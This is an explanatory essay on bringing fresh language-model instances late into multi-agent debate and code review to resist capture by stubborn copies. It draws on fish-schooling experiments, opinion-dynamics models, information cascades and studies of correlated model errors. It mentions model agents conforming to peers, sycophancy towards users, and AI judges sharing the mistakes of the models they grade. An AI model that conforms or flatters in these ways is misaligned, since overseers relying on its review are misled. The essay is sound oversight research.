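# Introducing fresh model instances late in AI debate and group deliberation

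## The proposal and the choices it leaves open

Some AI systems have several copies of a language model discuss a question before answering it, in the hope that the copies will catch one another's mistakes. But a few copies that are persuasive or rarely change their answers can pull the rest to their position, and the group then agrees without having learned anything about the question. One proposed safeguard is to hold some copies back until the others have formed positions, then bring them in without showing them the discussion.

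Suppose five copies of one model review a change to a website's login code and must say whether it is safe to merge into the working program. After a first reading, three call the change unsafe and two call it safe. They then read each other's comments and answer again over several rounds. In every round, the two that called it safe repeat their view in nearly the same words, without running a test. The other three switch one at a time, until all five favor merging. A sixth copy is then given the code but none of the comments, and it says the change is unsafe.

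Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announces a product that sends a team of AI agents to every proposed code change, so the setting is fairly ordinary. It is less clear how much weight to give the sixth answer. It is one answer against five, but three of those five reviewers held the same view before they read any comments.

### What a new instance lacks and what it shares

A language model answers by continuing the text it is given. This text is its context, which holds the instructions, the question, any documents and the earlier turns of the conversation. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, determine how it continues the text. An instance is one run of the model with its own context. The weights stay the same during a discussion, so whatever a reviewer has picked up from the other reviewers is in its context. A fresh instance is a new run whose context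 contains nothing from the discussion so far, though it can have the same weights as the five reviewers.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for its coding tool Claude Code, describes this arrangement. A subagent is a helper that the main instance can start. It begins with a fresh context, without the conversation history, and by default uses the same model as the main conversation. The tool also offers a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation. A fork of one of the five reviewers would also be a new instance, but it would start with all the comments in its context, so it could not serve as the sixth reviewer.

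Starting afresh removes only one of the ways reviewers can fail together. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, point out that agents can lose their independence before they interact, because instances of one model share its leanings, or through the interaction itself. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, similarly separates context independence (the reviewer has not read the conversation that produced the work) from model independence (the reviewer is a different model). The sixth reviewer has only context independence, so if the model tends to overlook a certain kind of login flaw, the sixth reviewer will tend to overlook it too. A fresh context does prevent contamination, which is a change in a model's answer caused by earlier claims or opinions in its context that are not evidence. Contamination is a concern because language models shift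 towards answers they are shown.

### Multi-agent debate and judged debate

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different procedures. In multi-agent debate, several instances propose answers, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise over a number of rounds to reach a common answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2024) presents this as a way to get better answers. In many versions, the participants themselves settle any remaining disagreement by majority vote. The five code reviewers are an example of this procedure.

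In judged debate, agents argue and a separate judge decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a judge who has seen the whole exchange picks the winner of this zero-sum game. The proposal relies on the claim that lying in the game is harder than refuting a lie, so each debater is supposed to keep the other from persuading the judge of something false. Irving and colleagues had a human judge in mind, though many later experiments use a language model.

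*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a variant of debate in which a proposer produces a solution and argues for it, and a critic may agree or disagree. It compares this with consultancy, where there is no critic and the judge hears only the proposer. A captured group can produce something very like consultancy. For example, a newcomer who reads only the last round of the code review will find five comments for merging and none against.

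A debate judge is already a kind of late entrant, because it takes no part in the argument and decides only after the debaters have taken their positions. It is fresh at first but becomes less so as it reads the debate.

### Capture, conformity and sycophancy

Capture happens when a group or judge adopts a subgroup's answer because the subgroup is persistent or persuasive rather than because of its evidence. The subgroup may be stubborn, meaning that its members keep asserting one answer and never update, like the two reviewers in the example. It may also be open to argument but good at persuading others.

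Conformity is narrower: a single participant changes its answer towards the one its peers give. Sycophancy is the same kind of change towards the answer a user favours. A group can suffer capture because its members conform, but a participant can also move towards its peers for a good reason. If one of the two reviewers had correctly pointed to a line elsewhere in the program that blocks the suspected attack, giving way would have been right.

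An observer who sees only that a reviewer changed its answer cannot tell which of these happened. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to distinguish such changes. Starting from the same answer each time, they ask an instance to answer again under three separate conditions: with no information about its peers, with only the peers' answers, and with the peers' answers and reasoning. If an instance changes its answer in the first condition, it was already unstable, and the change can't be attributed to its peers. They use the term "strict conformity" for an instance that keeps its answer when asked again alone but adopts a peer's answer after seeing what the peers chose. Other instances keep their answer when shown only the peers' answers but change it when they also see the reasoning.

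Even that last kind of change may not be based on good evidence, since reasoning can be fluent and wrong. At every level, a change may correct a wrong answer, replace a right answer with a wrong one, or replace one wrong answer with another. Conformity is therefore not necessarily harmful, and a captured group may still reach the right answer, because capture describes only why the group moved.

### Time, material and power

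Anyone who wants to build or test a safeguard that brings in a fresh instance late has to decide exactly when the instance enters, what it reads, and what effect its answer can have.

A fresh instance can enter at any point from before the first comment to after the group announces a decision. Late entry means joining, voting or judging only after the other participants have formed positions. In the example, the sixth reviewer could have joined when the other five were three to two against merging, three to two in favour, or unanimous.

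The material ranges from very little to everything:

- The question only. In the code review this is the proposed change and a request to say whether it is safe.
- The question and the evidence, such as test results or server logs that the reviewers have collected.
- The arguments as well, without names or vote counts.
- The whole transcript, with who said what and how the count moved.

The first two options allow a blind judgement, which is an answer that an instance gives before seeing anyone else's. Current practice in software is close to these options. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code recommends a reviewer in a fresh context that sees only the change and the criteria for judging it, not the reasoning that produced the change. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) also removes the original request, so the reviewer gets the finished work and a standard review prompt.

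The third option is harder to carry out than it sounds. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, a 2026 paper, the adjudicator sees the arguments but not the personas of the agents that made them, so that the verdict depends on the arguments alone. But five unsigned comments in favour of merging still look like five votes. To address this, one of the methods in Fadel and colleagues' paper combines near-duplicate texts, groups the rest by side, and adds a note that the number of arguments is not a reason to favour a side. It also brings back earlier texts for a side that has nearly vanished. In the code review, that would mean showing the sixth instance what the three doubters wrote before they gave way.

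Under all four options, whoever writes the question can bias the newcomer's answer. In Claude Code, the main instance writes the message that sets a subagent's task, and most subagents also load the project's standing instructions and memory files. If a captured group writes "please confirm that this change is safe," a model inclined to sycophancy may agree, even if it has seen none of the group's comments. Asking for problems instead can bias the answer the other way. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so dissent from such a reviewer is weak evidence that the group was captured.

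The newcomer can have one vote, the final verdict, the right to reopen the question, or less power than any of these. According to Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, an AI reviewer's findings do not approve or block a change on their own, but an engineer can choose to block merges based on them. The reviewer reads the same material in either case, so its power can be set separately from what it reads.

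Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, distinguishes substitution, where an outside ballot replaces one member's ballot; addition, where it joins the others; and override, where it can replace the decision outright. If *s* of *k* members vote yes on a yes-or-no question, with *k* odd, the margin is |2*s* − *k*|. Substituting one ballot can change the result only if the margin is 1. In the code review, a sixth reviewer that votes "unsafe" in place of one of the "safe" voters reverses a three-to-two decision to merge, but not a four-to-one decision. Reversing a five-to-none decision would take three such substitutions. If fresh instances are instead added to those five votes, and all of them vote "unsafe", it takes five to force a tie and six to win.

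So the later a single vote arrives, the less likely it is to change the outcome, at least where capture is already well advanced. Giving the sixth instance the final verdict avoids this problem, but if it reads only the question and decides alone, the result is as good as one answer from one instance, and the work of the other five is wasted.

The right to reopen the discussion lies somewhere in between. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, a 2025 paper on scoring creative writing, includes a "Reflect Agent" that reads a judge's assessment and the arguments behind it, and may override the assessment or trigger a new evaluation. If the same five reviewers resume with their contexts intact, those contexts still contain everything that swayed them. Starting over with five new reviewers may remove the two most insistent ones, but it also discards anything useful that the first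 group worked out.

### When lateness can matter

If a fresh instance helps, it does so because information has gone from the context. Song points out that a new review session has no memory of earlier ones, "whether one second or one year has passed". The passage of time therefore makes no difference to the instance, though it may help a person who returns to a problem after a week to see it differently.

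An instance with weights *w* and context *x* gives the answer *a* with probability P(*a* | *w*, *x*), which does not depend on when it is asked. If the sixth reviewer reads only the question *q*, its chance of saying "unsafe" is P(unsafe | *w*, *q*) both before the discussion starts and after ten rounds of it. Two runs may still give different answers, because a model's output usually involves some randomness, but the probability of each answer is the same.

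Lateness can then affect the answer in only a few ways. New evidence may have come in, such as when a reviewer has run the tests and the newcomer reads the results. (It matters who chose the tests, because two reviewers bent on merging could run only those they expect to pass.) Or the newcomer may read some of the discussion, which did not exist earlier. In both cases, any difference in the answer comes from the change in *x*.

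The remaining possibility is that joining late protected the sixth reviewer from lobbying. Had it joined at the start, the two insistent reviewers would have tried to persuade it along with the rest. This is a real benefit, but the organiser could achieve it equally well by recording the sixth reviewer's answer at the outset and counting it at the end, without ever letting it read a comment. Late entry also protects less than it seems to if the newcomer will read the transcript, because participants who expect a late reader can write to persuade it.

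The time of entry can also matter for how the newcomer's answer affects the others, even if the answer itself is the same. A dissenting comment may encourage two reviewers who still have doubts, but it can't have that effect once all five reviewers agree. An experiment on the effect of lateness alone would vary the time of entry and hold the material and the newcomer's power fixed. No published experiment appears to have done this.

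### The majority's view and the true answer

Even if the sixth reviewer brings the group back to "unsafe", the safeguard may not have worked, because the majority who held that view before the discussion may have been wrong.

Suppose first that the login code has a flaw. Then the three doubters were right, the two insistent reviewers led the group into an error, and returning to the original majority view corrects it. Now suppose that the code is fine, the three misread a line, and the two were right but argued by repetition. This is still capture, because the others gave in to persistence rather than evidence, but the group reached the right answer. A fresh instance with the same weights may well misread the same line. It would then restore the majority's view and make the decision worse.

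Restoring the majority and reaching the true answer are therefore different goals that need separate tests. Some settings allow only one of these goals. Fadel and colleagues have their agents discuss contested questions with no correct answer. In the judged debate of Irving and colleagues, two debaters take opposite sides, so there is no majority to restore.

The best version of the proposal also depends on the goal. Someone who only wants the majority's view can count blind judgements collected before the discussion, without adding a late instance. If the goal is to find the true answer, there is a reason to let the discussion run, because it may turn up evidence that no reviewer had at the start. The newcomer should then see that evidence without the pressure that came with it, but the two are hard to separate when both are in text written by the same five reviewers.

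## Models and fish experiments on stubborn minorities and uncommitted members

Researchers have studied the idea that neutral members can protect a group from a determined minority most closely in animals that travel together. When fish in a school prefer different destinations, the school has to choose one or split up, and a few determined fish can decide for the rest. Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011), in *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, found that fish with no preference made a school harder to manipulate under a wide range of conditions, both in simulations and with live fish. Earlier writers had expected such uncommitted members to make a group easier to manipulate.

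### The simulated groups

In the main simulation, individuals move towards one of two targets. They avoid collisions, stay near their neighbours and line up their direction of travel with them. An individual's preference is an arrow that points at one target, and a longer arrow means a stronger preference. Each individual's movement combines its own arrow with the pull of its neighbours, so individuals with stronger preferences are also more stubborn, meaning harder to influence, though they can still give way.

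In a model by Couzin and colleagues, six individuals prefer one target with strength 0.3, and five prefer another. If the five have a preference of the same strength, the six usually win. As the preference of the five grows stronger, they win more often, until they determine where the group goes. The researchers then added members with a preference strength of about zero. When the minority's strength was 0.40 or 0.42, adding them tended to return control to the six. Princeton University's *Less knowledge, more power*, a plain-language account of the study, reports that fewer than ten were enough even against the most forceful minority tested. From about 20, however, noise began to take over because too few members had a preference to guide the group.

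This happens because members follow what looks like the prevailing view. The five rarely give way, which makes their view look more popular than it is, so some of the six begin to follow them. An uncommitted member has no view to defend, so it joins whichever side is more numerous around it, and even a majority of one can grow this way.

Couzin and colleagues checked this with two simpler models that leave out movement. In one, individuals are points in a network whose links keep changing. Each holds one of two opinions and tends to adopt the one that most of its contacts seem to hold, but those with strong preferences switch less readily. With few uncommitted members, the only stable outcome is minority control. Once the uncommitted share passes a threshold, a stable state of majority control appears, together with an unstable, undecided state (a saddle-node bifurcation). A group close to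 the unstable state will move away from it to one side or the other. If minority control is still stable past the threshold, a group already in that state could stay there when uncommitted members arrive.

A minority with a strong enough preference relative to its numbers wins however many uncommitted members there are, while one with a weak enough preference loses to the majority even when there are none.

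### The fish experiment

Golden shiners are small freshwater fish that school strongly. The researchers trained six to swim to a blue target and five to swim to a yellow one. Shiners are naturally drawn to yellow, so the minority had the stronger preference. The school also included 0, 5 or 10 untrained fish, and the researchers ran 18 trials for each number. In a control experiment, they trained the majority to swim to the yellow target, so the majority had the stronger preference.

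| Untrained fish | Majority wins, minority has the stronger preference | Majority wins, majority has the stronger preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | just under 20% | 12 of 18 |
| 5 | about half | 16 of 18 |
| 10 | about two thirds | 11 of 18 |

The increase in the middle column is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the differences in the control are not (p = 0.71). The percentages come from press accounts, which differ slightly on the last figure. Princeton University gives "nearly 70 percent", while Live Science's *Democracy May Depend on the Ignorant* gives "more than 60 percent". Twelve wins in 18 trials would fit both.

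The untrained fish's own colour preference can't explain this result, because shiners lean towards yellow, the minority's target. It is harder to rule out that the untrained fish just made the school's choice more random. Randomness alone would raise the majority's share from under 20% to half, and a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 18 tosses about one time in eight. The control is some evidence against this explanation, because the majority won 16 of 18 trials with five untrained fish present, which would be very unlikely if the school were choosing at random, but the samples are small.

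Ioannou, who ran the trials, did not know the hypothesis. But according to *Behind the scenes* (2015), a blog post based on interviews with the researchers, the fish's preference for yellow surprised the team, and they considered discarding the data. They realised only later that their models predicted untrained fish would have an effect only where one side had the stronger preference. The experiment is therefore a somewhat weaker test of the models than if the team had made that prediction in advance.

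Neither target was the right answer, so the study is about majority control, not accuracy. Couzin and colleagues point out that the effect holds back any strong minority preference, "regardless of the intrinsic quality or value of that view". In the code review, it would equally hold back two reviewers who were insistent because they had found the decisive line.

The study also doesn't test late entry, because the uncommitted fish and simulated members were there from the start, before either side had won anyone over.

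### How conversion before entry can reverse the effect

Suppose six members each have weight 1 and five members on the other side each have weight 1.4, so the minority leads 7 to 6. Two newcomers of weight 1 then join. If they side with the larger group, the majority takes the lead, 8 to 7. If they side with the more forceful group, the minority's lead grows to 9 to 6.

Now suppose that the newcomers arrive after the five have converted two of the six. The subgroup now leads 7 to 4, so newcomers who side with the larger group strengthen the subgroup. If they had arrived at the start, the same rule would have led them to join the original majority and help it prevail.

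A single conversion would have been enough to reverse the majority, from six against five to five against six. In the code review, three of the five reviewers oppose merging, so if one of them switches, the count becomes three to two in favour. If the sixth reviewer relies on the vote count, it has to arrive before the switch or see the other reviewers' initial answers instead of their current ones.

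The calculation treats the newcomers' choice as final, but in a real group everyone can keep changing sides. *Heterogeneous Preference and Local Nonlinearity in Consensus Decision Making* (2016), which Hartnett co-wrote after working on the fish study, models this continued switching and varies how sharply members respond to the opinions around them. At one extreme, an uncommitted member responds proportionally by copying a random neighbour, so with six neighbours against five it sides with the six about 55% of the time. At the other, it always follows the majority of its neighbours. Uncommitted members reinforce the majority when responses are close to proportional, but help a strongly biased minority when responses are very sharp.

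This seems odd, since strict majority rule goes purely by numbers. A likely reason is that the sharper response applies to everyone. Weakly committed members of the majority switch as soon as they are outnumbered locally, while strongly committed members of the minority hold out and become the core of a new local majority.

Sarkanych, Sevinchan and colleagues (2024), in *Consensus decision making on a complete graph*, studied a version of this model in which every member sees every other. In one case, 70% of members have no preference, and the rest are split 60 to 40. The majority has a bias of 1.5, where 1 means no bias. The minority prevails once its bias exceeds a tipping point of about 1.85. In an evenly divided group, a member with bias *ω* feels a pull of (*ω* − 1)/(*ω* + 1) towards its preferred side. At the tipping point, this pull is 0.2 for the majority and 0.3 for the minority,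 so the two sides balance (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3). This balance does not depend on the number of uncommitted members, so adding more would not move the tipping point much.

People with no preference seem to respond to how many others hold a view, at least in a simple game. In *Local majority-with-inertia rule can explain global consensus dynamics*, Gaisbauer, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese (2022) gave 342 groups of seven online players up to 50 rounds to agree on blue or yellow, with a bonus that shrank each round. Players saw only the choices of those they were linked to. Indifferent players tended to follow the majority they could see, with some inclination to repeat their own last choice. But one player with an extra reward for a particular colour could steer the group towards it. When nobody else cares about the outcome, indifferent players have no opposing majority to restore. The experiment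 did not test whether language models respond to how many agents hold a view or to how forcefully they argue for it.

### Neutral members who do not stay neutral

An uncommitted member that listens to the others may soon stop being uncommitted. *Decision making in heterogeneous self-propelled particle systems* (Estrada-Rodriguez, Villegas-Morral and Wolfram, 2025) examines this in a model that combines swarming with changing opinions. Opinions run from −1 to 1. Five "leaders" have a strong pull towards 1, six "followers" have a pull one tenth as strong towards −1, and ten uncommitted members start at zero with no pull of their own.

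The first model included opinions but not movement. When the uncommitted members had no contact with the others, the average opinion settled at about 0.8, close to what the leaders wanted. When everyone influenced everyone, the uncommitted members adopted the leaders' view and the whole group moved towards it. The average fell to about 0.3, closer to the majority's preference but still on the leaders' side of neutral, only when the uncommitted members stayed at zero permanently and influenced the followers but not the leaders.

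The full model, with 20 leaders, 50 followers and 20 permanently neutral members, gave more mixed results. The group ended up heading for the majority's target in about 43% of 200 runs and for the leaders' target in about 20%. In most of the other runs, it circled or went in another direction. When the pull on the leaders was much stronger, the group never chose the majority's target, however many neutral members it had.

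Estrada-Rodriguez and colleagues consider permanent neutrality the closest match to the experiment, because nobody has observed untrained fish developing a preference over time. Permanent neutrality is a poor match for a fresh instance that joins a discussion, because the instance reads the arguments to form a view and would contribute little to the decision if it stayed neutral.

### Members who never give way

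The determined fish could still be persuaded, but the two insistent reviewers in the code example never change their answer. Modellers call members who never change their opinion zealots. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) distinguishes one-sided zealotry, where all zealots hold the same opinion, from mixed zealotry, where they hold different ones.

The simplest model with zealots is the voter model. At each step, a randomly chosen member copies the opinion of another randomly chosen member, unless the first is a zealot, in which case nothing happens. Let *s* be the share of members who can be persuaded, *z*₊ and *z*₋ the shares of zealots for the two opinions, and *z* their sum. If *x* is the share of all members who are persuadable and currently hold the + opinion, the switching rates in *Breaking coexistence* (2025) give

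d*x*/d*t* = *s z*₊ − *z x*

so *x* settles at *s z*₊/*z*. If all the zealots are on the + side, *z*₊ equals *z* and every persuadable member ends up with them. Adding more persuadable members leaves this result unchanged and only delays it. Two zealots among five reviewers make up a share of 0.4. Five more reviewers who copy others in this way would reduce the share to 0.2, and the group would approach the same unanimous answer half as fast.

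A zealot on the other side does change the result. With two zealots for "safe" and one for "unsafe", about two thirds of the persuadable members hold "safe" on average, and the group never settles. A fresh instance could act as the opposing zealot if it answered without reading the discussion, never revised its answer, and the others saw that answer in every round. Unlike the uncommitted fish, it would be useful because its answer stayed fixed.

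Zealots also keep their influence as a group grows. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites a result that, in the voter model with equal numbers of zealots on both sides, the spread of the final vote depends on the number of zealots, not the size of the electorate, so adding thousands of voters who copy others would not make the outcome more predictable.

In richer models, the time of entry can matter. Colaiori and Castellano (2016), in *Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation*, let members be undecided as well as for or against the zealots' opinion. Above a critical share of zealots, their opinion always takes over. Below it, the outcome depends on what tends to happen when two persuadable members with opposite opinions meet:

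- If the zealots' opinion gains on average, it wins however few zealots there are.
- If neither opinion gains and more members become undecided, opposition survives only if it starts above a critical mass, even when zealots are very rare.
- If the opposing opinion gains and more members become undecided, then with few enough zealots even a handful of dissenters can keep it alive.

In a group of the second type, the majority would soon win over a lone fresh dissenter who arrives after everyone has agreed, while several arriving together might revive the opposition. In a group of the third type, one might be enough. These models don't establish which type a group of language models would resemble, so critical mass in such groups has to be measured directly.

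### Delay without prevention

Uncommitted members also give the group more time in the model from *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues, 2026). Informed members pull the group in two different directions, and it may compromise on one in between. Uncommitted members pull neither way but add damping, like friction. In a network of two tightly knit halves with few links between them, compromise becomes impossible once the two preferred directions are too far apart.

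Damping doesn't move that threshold, but just beyond it, damping makes the group stay longer near the lost compromise before polarising. If the disagreement grows steadily, the visible break therefore comes later, when the conflict is greater. Colombo and colleagues compare this with ten runs of an experiment in which 100 small robots chose between two identical sites and, at any given time, some robots signalled no preference. The robots decided gradually, which is consistent with the model, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and the researchers call the data "supportive rather than decisive".

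The model is about keeping a compromise, which a yes-or-no question about merging code doesn't allow. Its distinction between delaying capture and preventing it still applies to experiments on debate. If researchers stop after three rounds and find that an extra instance has kept the group from being captured, the instance may only have delayed the capture. A delay is still useful if someone uses the time to run a test.

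### Groups whose members are replaced

A fresh instance that answers before reading anyone else's view has its own opinion, unlike an untrained fish. Models of turnover fit this case better because their newcomers arrive with opinions that are independent of the group.

Carletti, Fanelli and colleagues (2007), in *Opinion Dynamics in an Open Community*, modelled a group whose opinions lie between 0 and 1. At regular intervals, *M* of its *N* members leave at random, and newcomers with random opinions replace them. If the group starts in full agreement at *O*₀, its average opinion after *n* replacements is approximately

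½ + (*O*₀ − ½)(1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ

If ten members all agree on 0.9 and are then replaced one at a time, the average falls to about 0.64 after ten replacements and keeps drifting towards 0.5. The final state is the same whether replacement begins at the start or after everyone has agreed.

This is the most encouraging result here for late entry, but it holds only if replacement continues and no members are stubborn. The group also drifts to 0.5 only because that is the newcomers' average opinion. If fresh instances of a model shared a mistaken leaning, replacement would move the group towards that mistake.

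Adding newcomers slowly may also leave a group's structure intact. *Opinion groups formation and dynamics* (Grauwin and Jensen, 2012) presents a model in which members influence each other only when their opinions are already close. At low turnover, existing opinion groups absorb the newcomers and stay distinct, even as their membership changes completely over time. Only much higher turnover breaks the groups up.

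Replacing members frequently can prevent lasting agreement. *Opinions, Conflicts and Consensus* (2012) models people editing a shared article. Editors change the article when it differs too much from their own view, and newcomers with random opinions replace some of them. Any newcomer might find the article unacceptable and reopen the dispute, so the group never settles for good. A follow-up, *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014), describes peaceful periods that end in renewed conflict, whereas a fixed set of editors would in theory always reach consensus. Newcomers reopen disputes whether or not the existing text was right, so a code review that kept adding fresh reviewers who could reopen it would also need a rule for when to stop.

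## What a blind judgement is worth, and how independent copies of one model are

Newcomers who arrive with their own opinions can unsettle an agreement, but this only helps if those opinions carry information that the group lacks. Economists have modelled what groups lose when people see each other's choices before making their own, and these models can be used to calculate how much a blind judgement is worth. Its worth depends heavily on whether the judges make their mistakes independently, which copies of one language model often don't do.

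### How a group stops learning

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagine people who decide one after another whether to adopt something new, such as a type of seed. Each has a private piece of evidence that points to the right choice with probability *p* > ½. Each also sees all earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them. Nobody in the model is stubborn or wants to fit in.

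The first person has only her own evidence and follows it, so the second person can infer it from her choice. If his evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If the first two people made the same choice, the third should copy them even when her own evidence points the other way. The first choice reveals one piece of evidence and the second probably reveals another, so together they outweigh hers. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was and copies too, as does everyone after him, in what is called an informational cascade. If the first two made different choices, those choices cancel out, and the third person decides as if she were first.

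With evidence that is right 70% of the time, the first two people start a cascade on the right choice in 59.5% of cases and on the wrong one in 19.5%. In the other 21%, the process starts again with the next two. Over a long sequence, the probability of ending up in the right cascade is

*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

or about 75%.

One person alone would be right 70% of the time, so a queue of any length adds only five percentage points. If people could also see each other's evidence, they would eventually be almost certain of the right answer. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) shows that cascades achieve less than half of this possible improvement, and less than a fifth when each person alone is right 70% of the time.

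Unlike capture, a cascade can start without anyone being persistent or persuasive, but the two can look the same from outside. If five code reviewers all favour merging, three may have given in to the other two, or the later reviewers may each have sensibly deferred to the first few comments, and in either case the later agreement adds no evidence.

Participants in a multi-agent debate answer several times and read each other's reasons. Answering repeatedly doesn't help much by itself. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) shows that, in a model with normally distributed evidence, a group of any size whose members see only each other's actions eventually learns more slowly than four people who share their evidence. Reasons can help more, but only if they contain evidence, such as a reviewer's report of a failed test, rather than just a verdict like "looks fine to me."

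A cascade is easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. The two matching choices that start one favour their answer by about 3 to 1, and these odds stay the same even if a thousand more people join. If someone who has seen none of the choices then disagrees, their judgement favours the other answer by 7 to 3, and the probability that the cascade is right falls from 75% to 57%. A second blind judgement against it would lower the probability to 36%. If five people had instead agreed independently, the odds for their answer would be about 69 to 1, and one dissenter would only reduce them to about 30 to 1.

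So a late blind judgement can deserve much more weight than a single vote against five. But weighing it requires knowing how the five came to agree, which the final count doesn't show.

New public evidence also breaks cascades. In one of the 1992 paper's examples, where *p* = 0.75, people end up in the right cascade 81% of the time if no new evidence comes out. This rises to 86% with an average of one new piece of evidence per thousand people, and to 98% with an average of ten.

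### Keeping some people from seeing earlier choices

Courts have long tried to limit the influence of early votes. According to the 2021 review, the Talmud has the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, vote from most junior to most senior, and US Navy courts still use a similar order. The 1992 paper goes further, suggesting that a group might do better if the first few people's choices stayed hidden until all of them had decided.

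Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, calls people who have to decide without seeing others' choices "guinea pigs". In an earlier version of the analysis, in the thesis *Theories of Learning in Economics* (2000), a planner makes some people decide at the same time as the first person. The rest then decide in turn and see all earlier choices. The best number of guinea pigs is always more than none and less than everyone. For 100 people whose evidence is right two thirds of the time, 21 should decide at the same time as the first person. The total benefit to the group is then about twice what it would be if all 100 decided in turn. Better evidence reduces the number needed, to 11 if it is right 80% of the time.

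Sgroi's planner stops at 21 guinea pigs because each person's own choice matters, and guinea pigs can't learn from others, so they choose no better than the first person would. A code review doesn't have this drawback, because only the group's final decision counts. If the reviewers' private judgements were the only source of information, the organiser should have all of them judge blind and then combine their answers. But Sgroi's model leaves out any new evidence they might find through discussion.

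Guinea pigs all decide at the beginning. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) instead scatters blind deciders throughout the sequence. Other people know how likely each person was to decide blind, but not who did. They can still detect a wrong cascade, because blind deciders depart from a wrong cascade more often than from a right one. If evidence is right 70% of the time, the rates are 70% and 30%.

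A wrong cascade may last forever if blind deciders become rare too quickly, but if they stay too common, their own mistakes keep the error rate high. The best long-run compromise is for the person in position *t* to decide blind with a probability proportional to 1/*t*. With 70% evidence, Peres and colleagues' formula gives about 24/*t*, so roughly the first 24 people all decide blind. About 113 of the first thousand people would decide blind, but only about 55 of the next nine thousand. The formula is for very long sequences, so it can't be applied directly to a group of five. It does give a reason to bring in blind judges late, but only if many later decisions can benefit from what they reveal.

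Peres and colleagues also describe an earlier model by Bernardo and Welch, in which some people put too much weight on their own evidence. Wrong cascades are sure to end only if these people ignore others' choices completely. This suggests that telling an instance to think for itself may be a poor substitute for withholding the discussion from it.

There are also options between telling newcomers nothing and telling them everything. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies a planner who controls what each newcomer learns about earlier results. What the planner reveals affects whether newcomers have a reason to try something uncertain and so produce new information for the group.

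### Five blind judges and a shared mistake

Now suppose that five people judge blind and the majority decides. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

where the terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five are right. Even three blind judges, at 78%, do better than a cascade of any length. This is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785: if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a large enough majority vote is almost always right.

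The result depends on independence. Suppose that with probability *c* all five judges share a single draw, so they are all right or all wrong together, and otherwise they judge independently. The majority is then right with probability

0.7*c* + 0.837(1 − *c*) = 0.837 − 0.137*c*

At *c* = 1, five judges are worth no more than one. They lose their advantage over the cascade at a *c* of about 0.61, and this threshold changes little with the quality of the evidence:

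| One judge is right | Cascade is right | Majority of five independent judges is right | *c* at which the advantage is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 68% | 0.62 |
| 70% | 75% | 84% | 0.61 |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 94% | 99% | 0.57 |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for real models. They also somewhat understate the blind judges' advantage, because they assume that people in the cascade still have independent evidence. If the same shared draw affected the cascade, its accuracy would fall too, and at 70% the blind vote would still be more accurate by about 0.084(1 − *c*).

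Fresh instances of a model draw their answers to a question independently from the same probabilities, but these probabilities differ between questions. A model that is right 70% of the time might have a 70% chance on every question, in which case a vote of five would raise its accuracy to 84%. It might instead always get the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong, so five copies would agree every time and voting would not help. In the formula, *c* is the fraction of questions on which the model behaves in this second way, with all copies effectively sharing one draw.

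Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model has only a 40% chance of getting a particular yes-or-no question right, a majority of five copies will be right 32% of the time, and a larger vote will do even worse. A vote among fresh instances shows which answer the model gives most often, and that answer may be wrong.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Using different models does not fully solve this problem, because they often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

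Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Shared mistakes matter for oversight because a judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. By their account, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured similarity using the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also studied how judges favour models that resemble them.

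Some of this agreement has other causes. Certain wrong answers would tempt almost anyone, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they chose at random. Errors in tests can also produce agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 gave the same answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. At least some of that agreement arose because the test was flawed.

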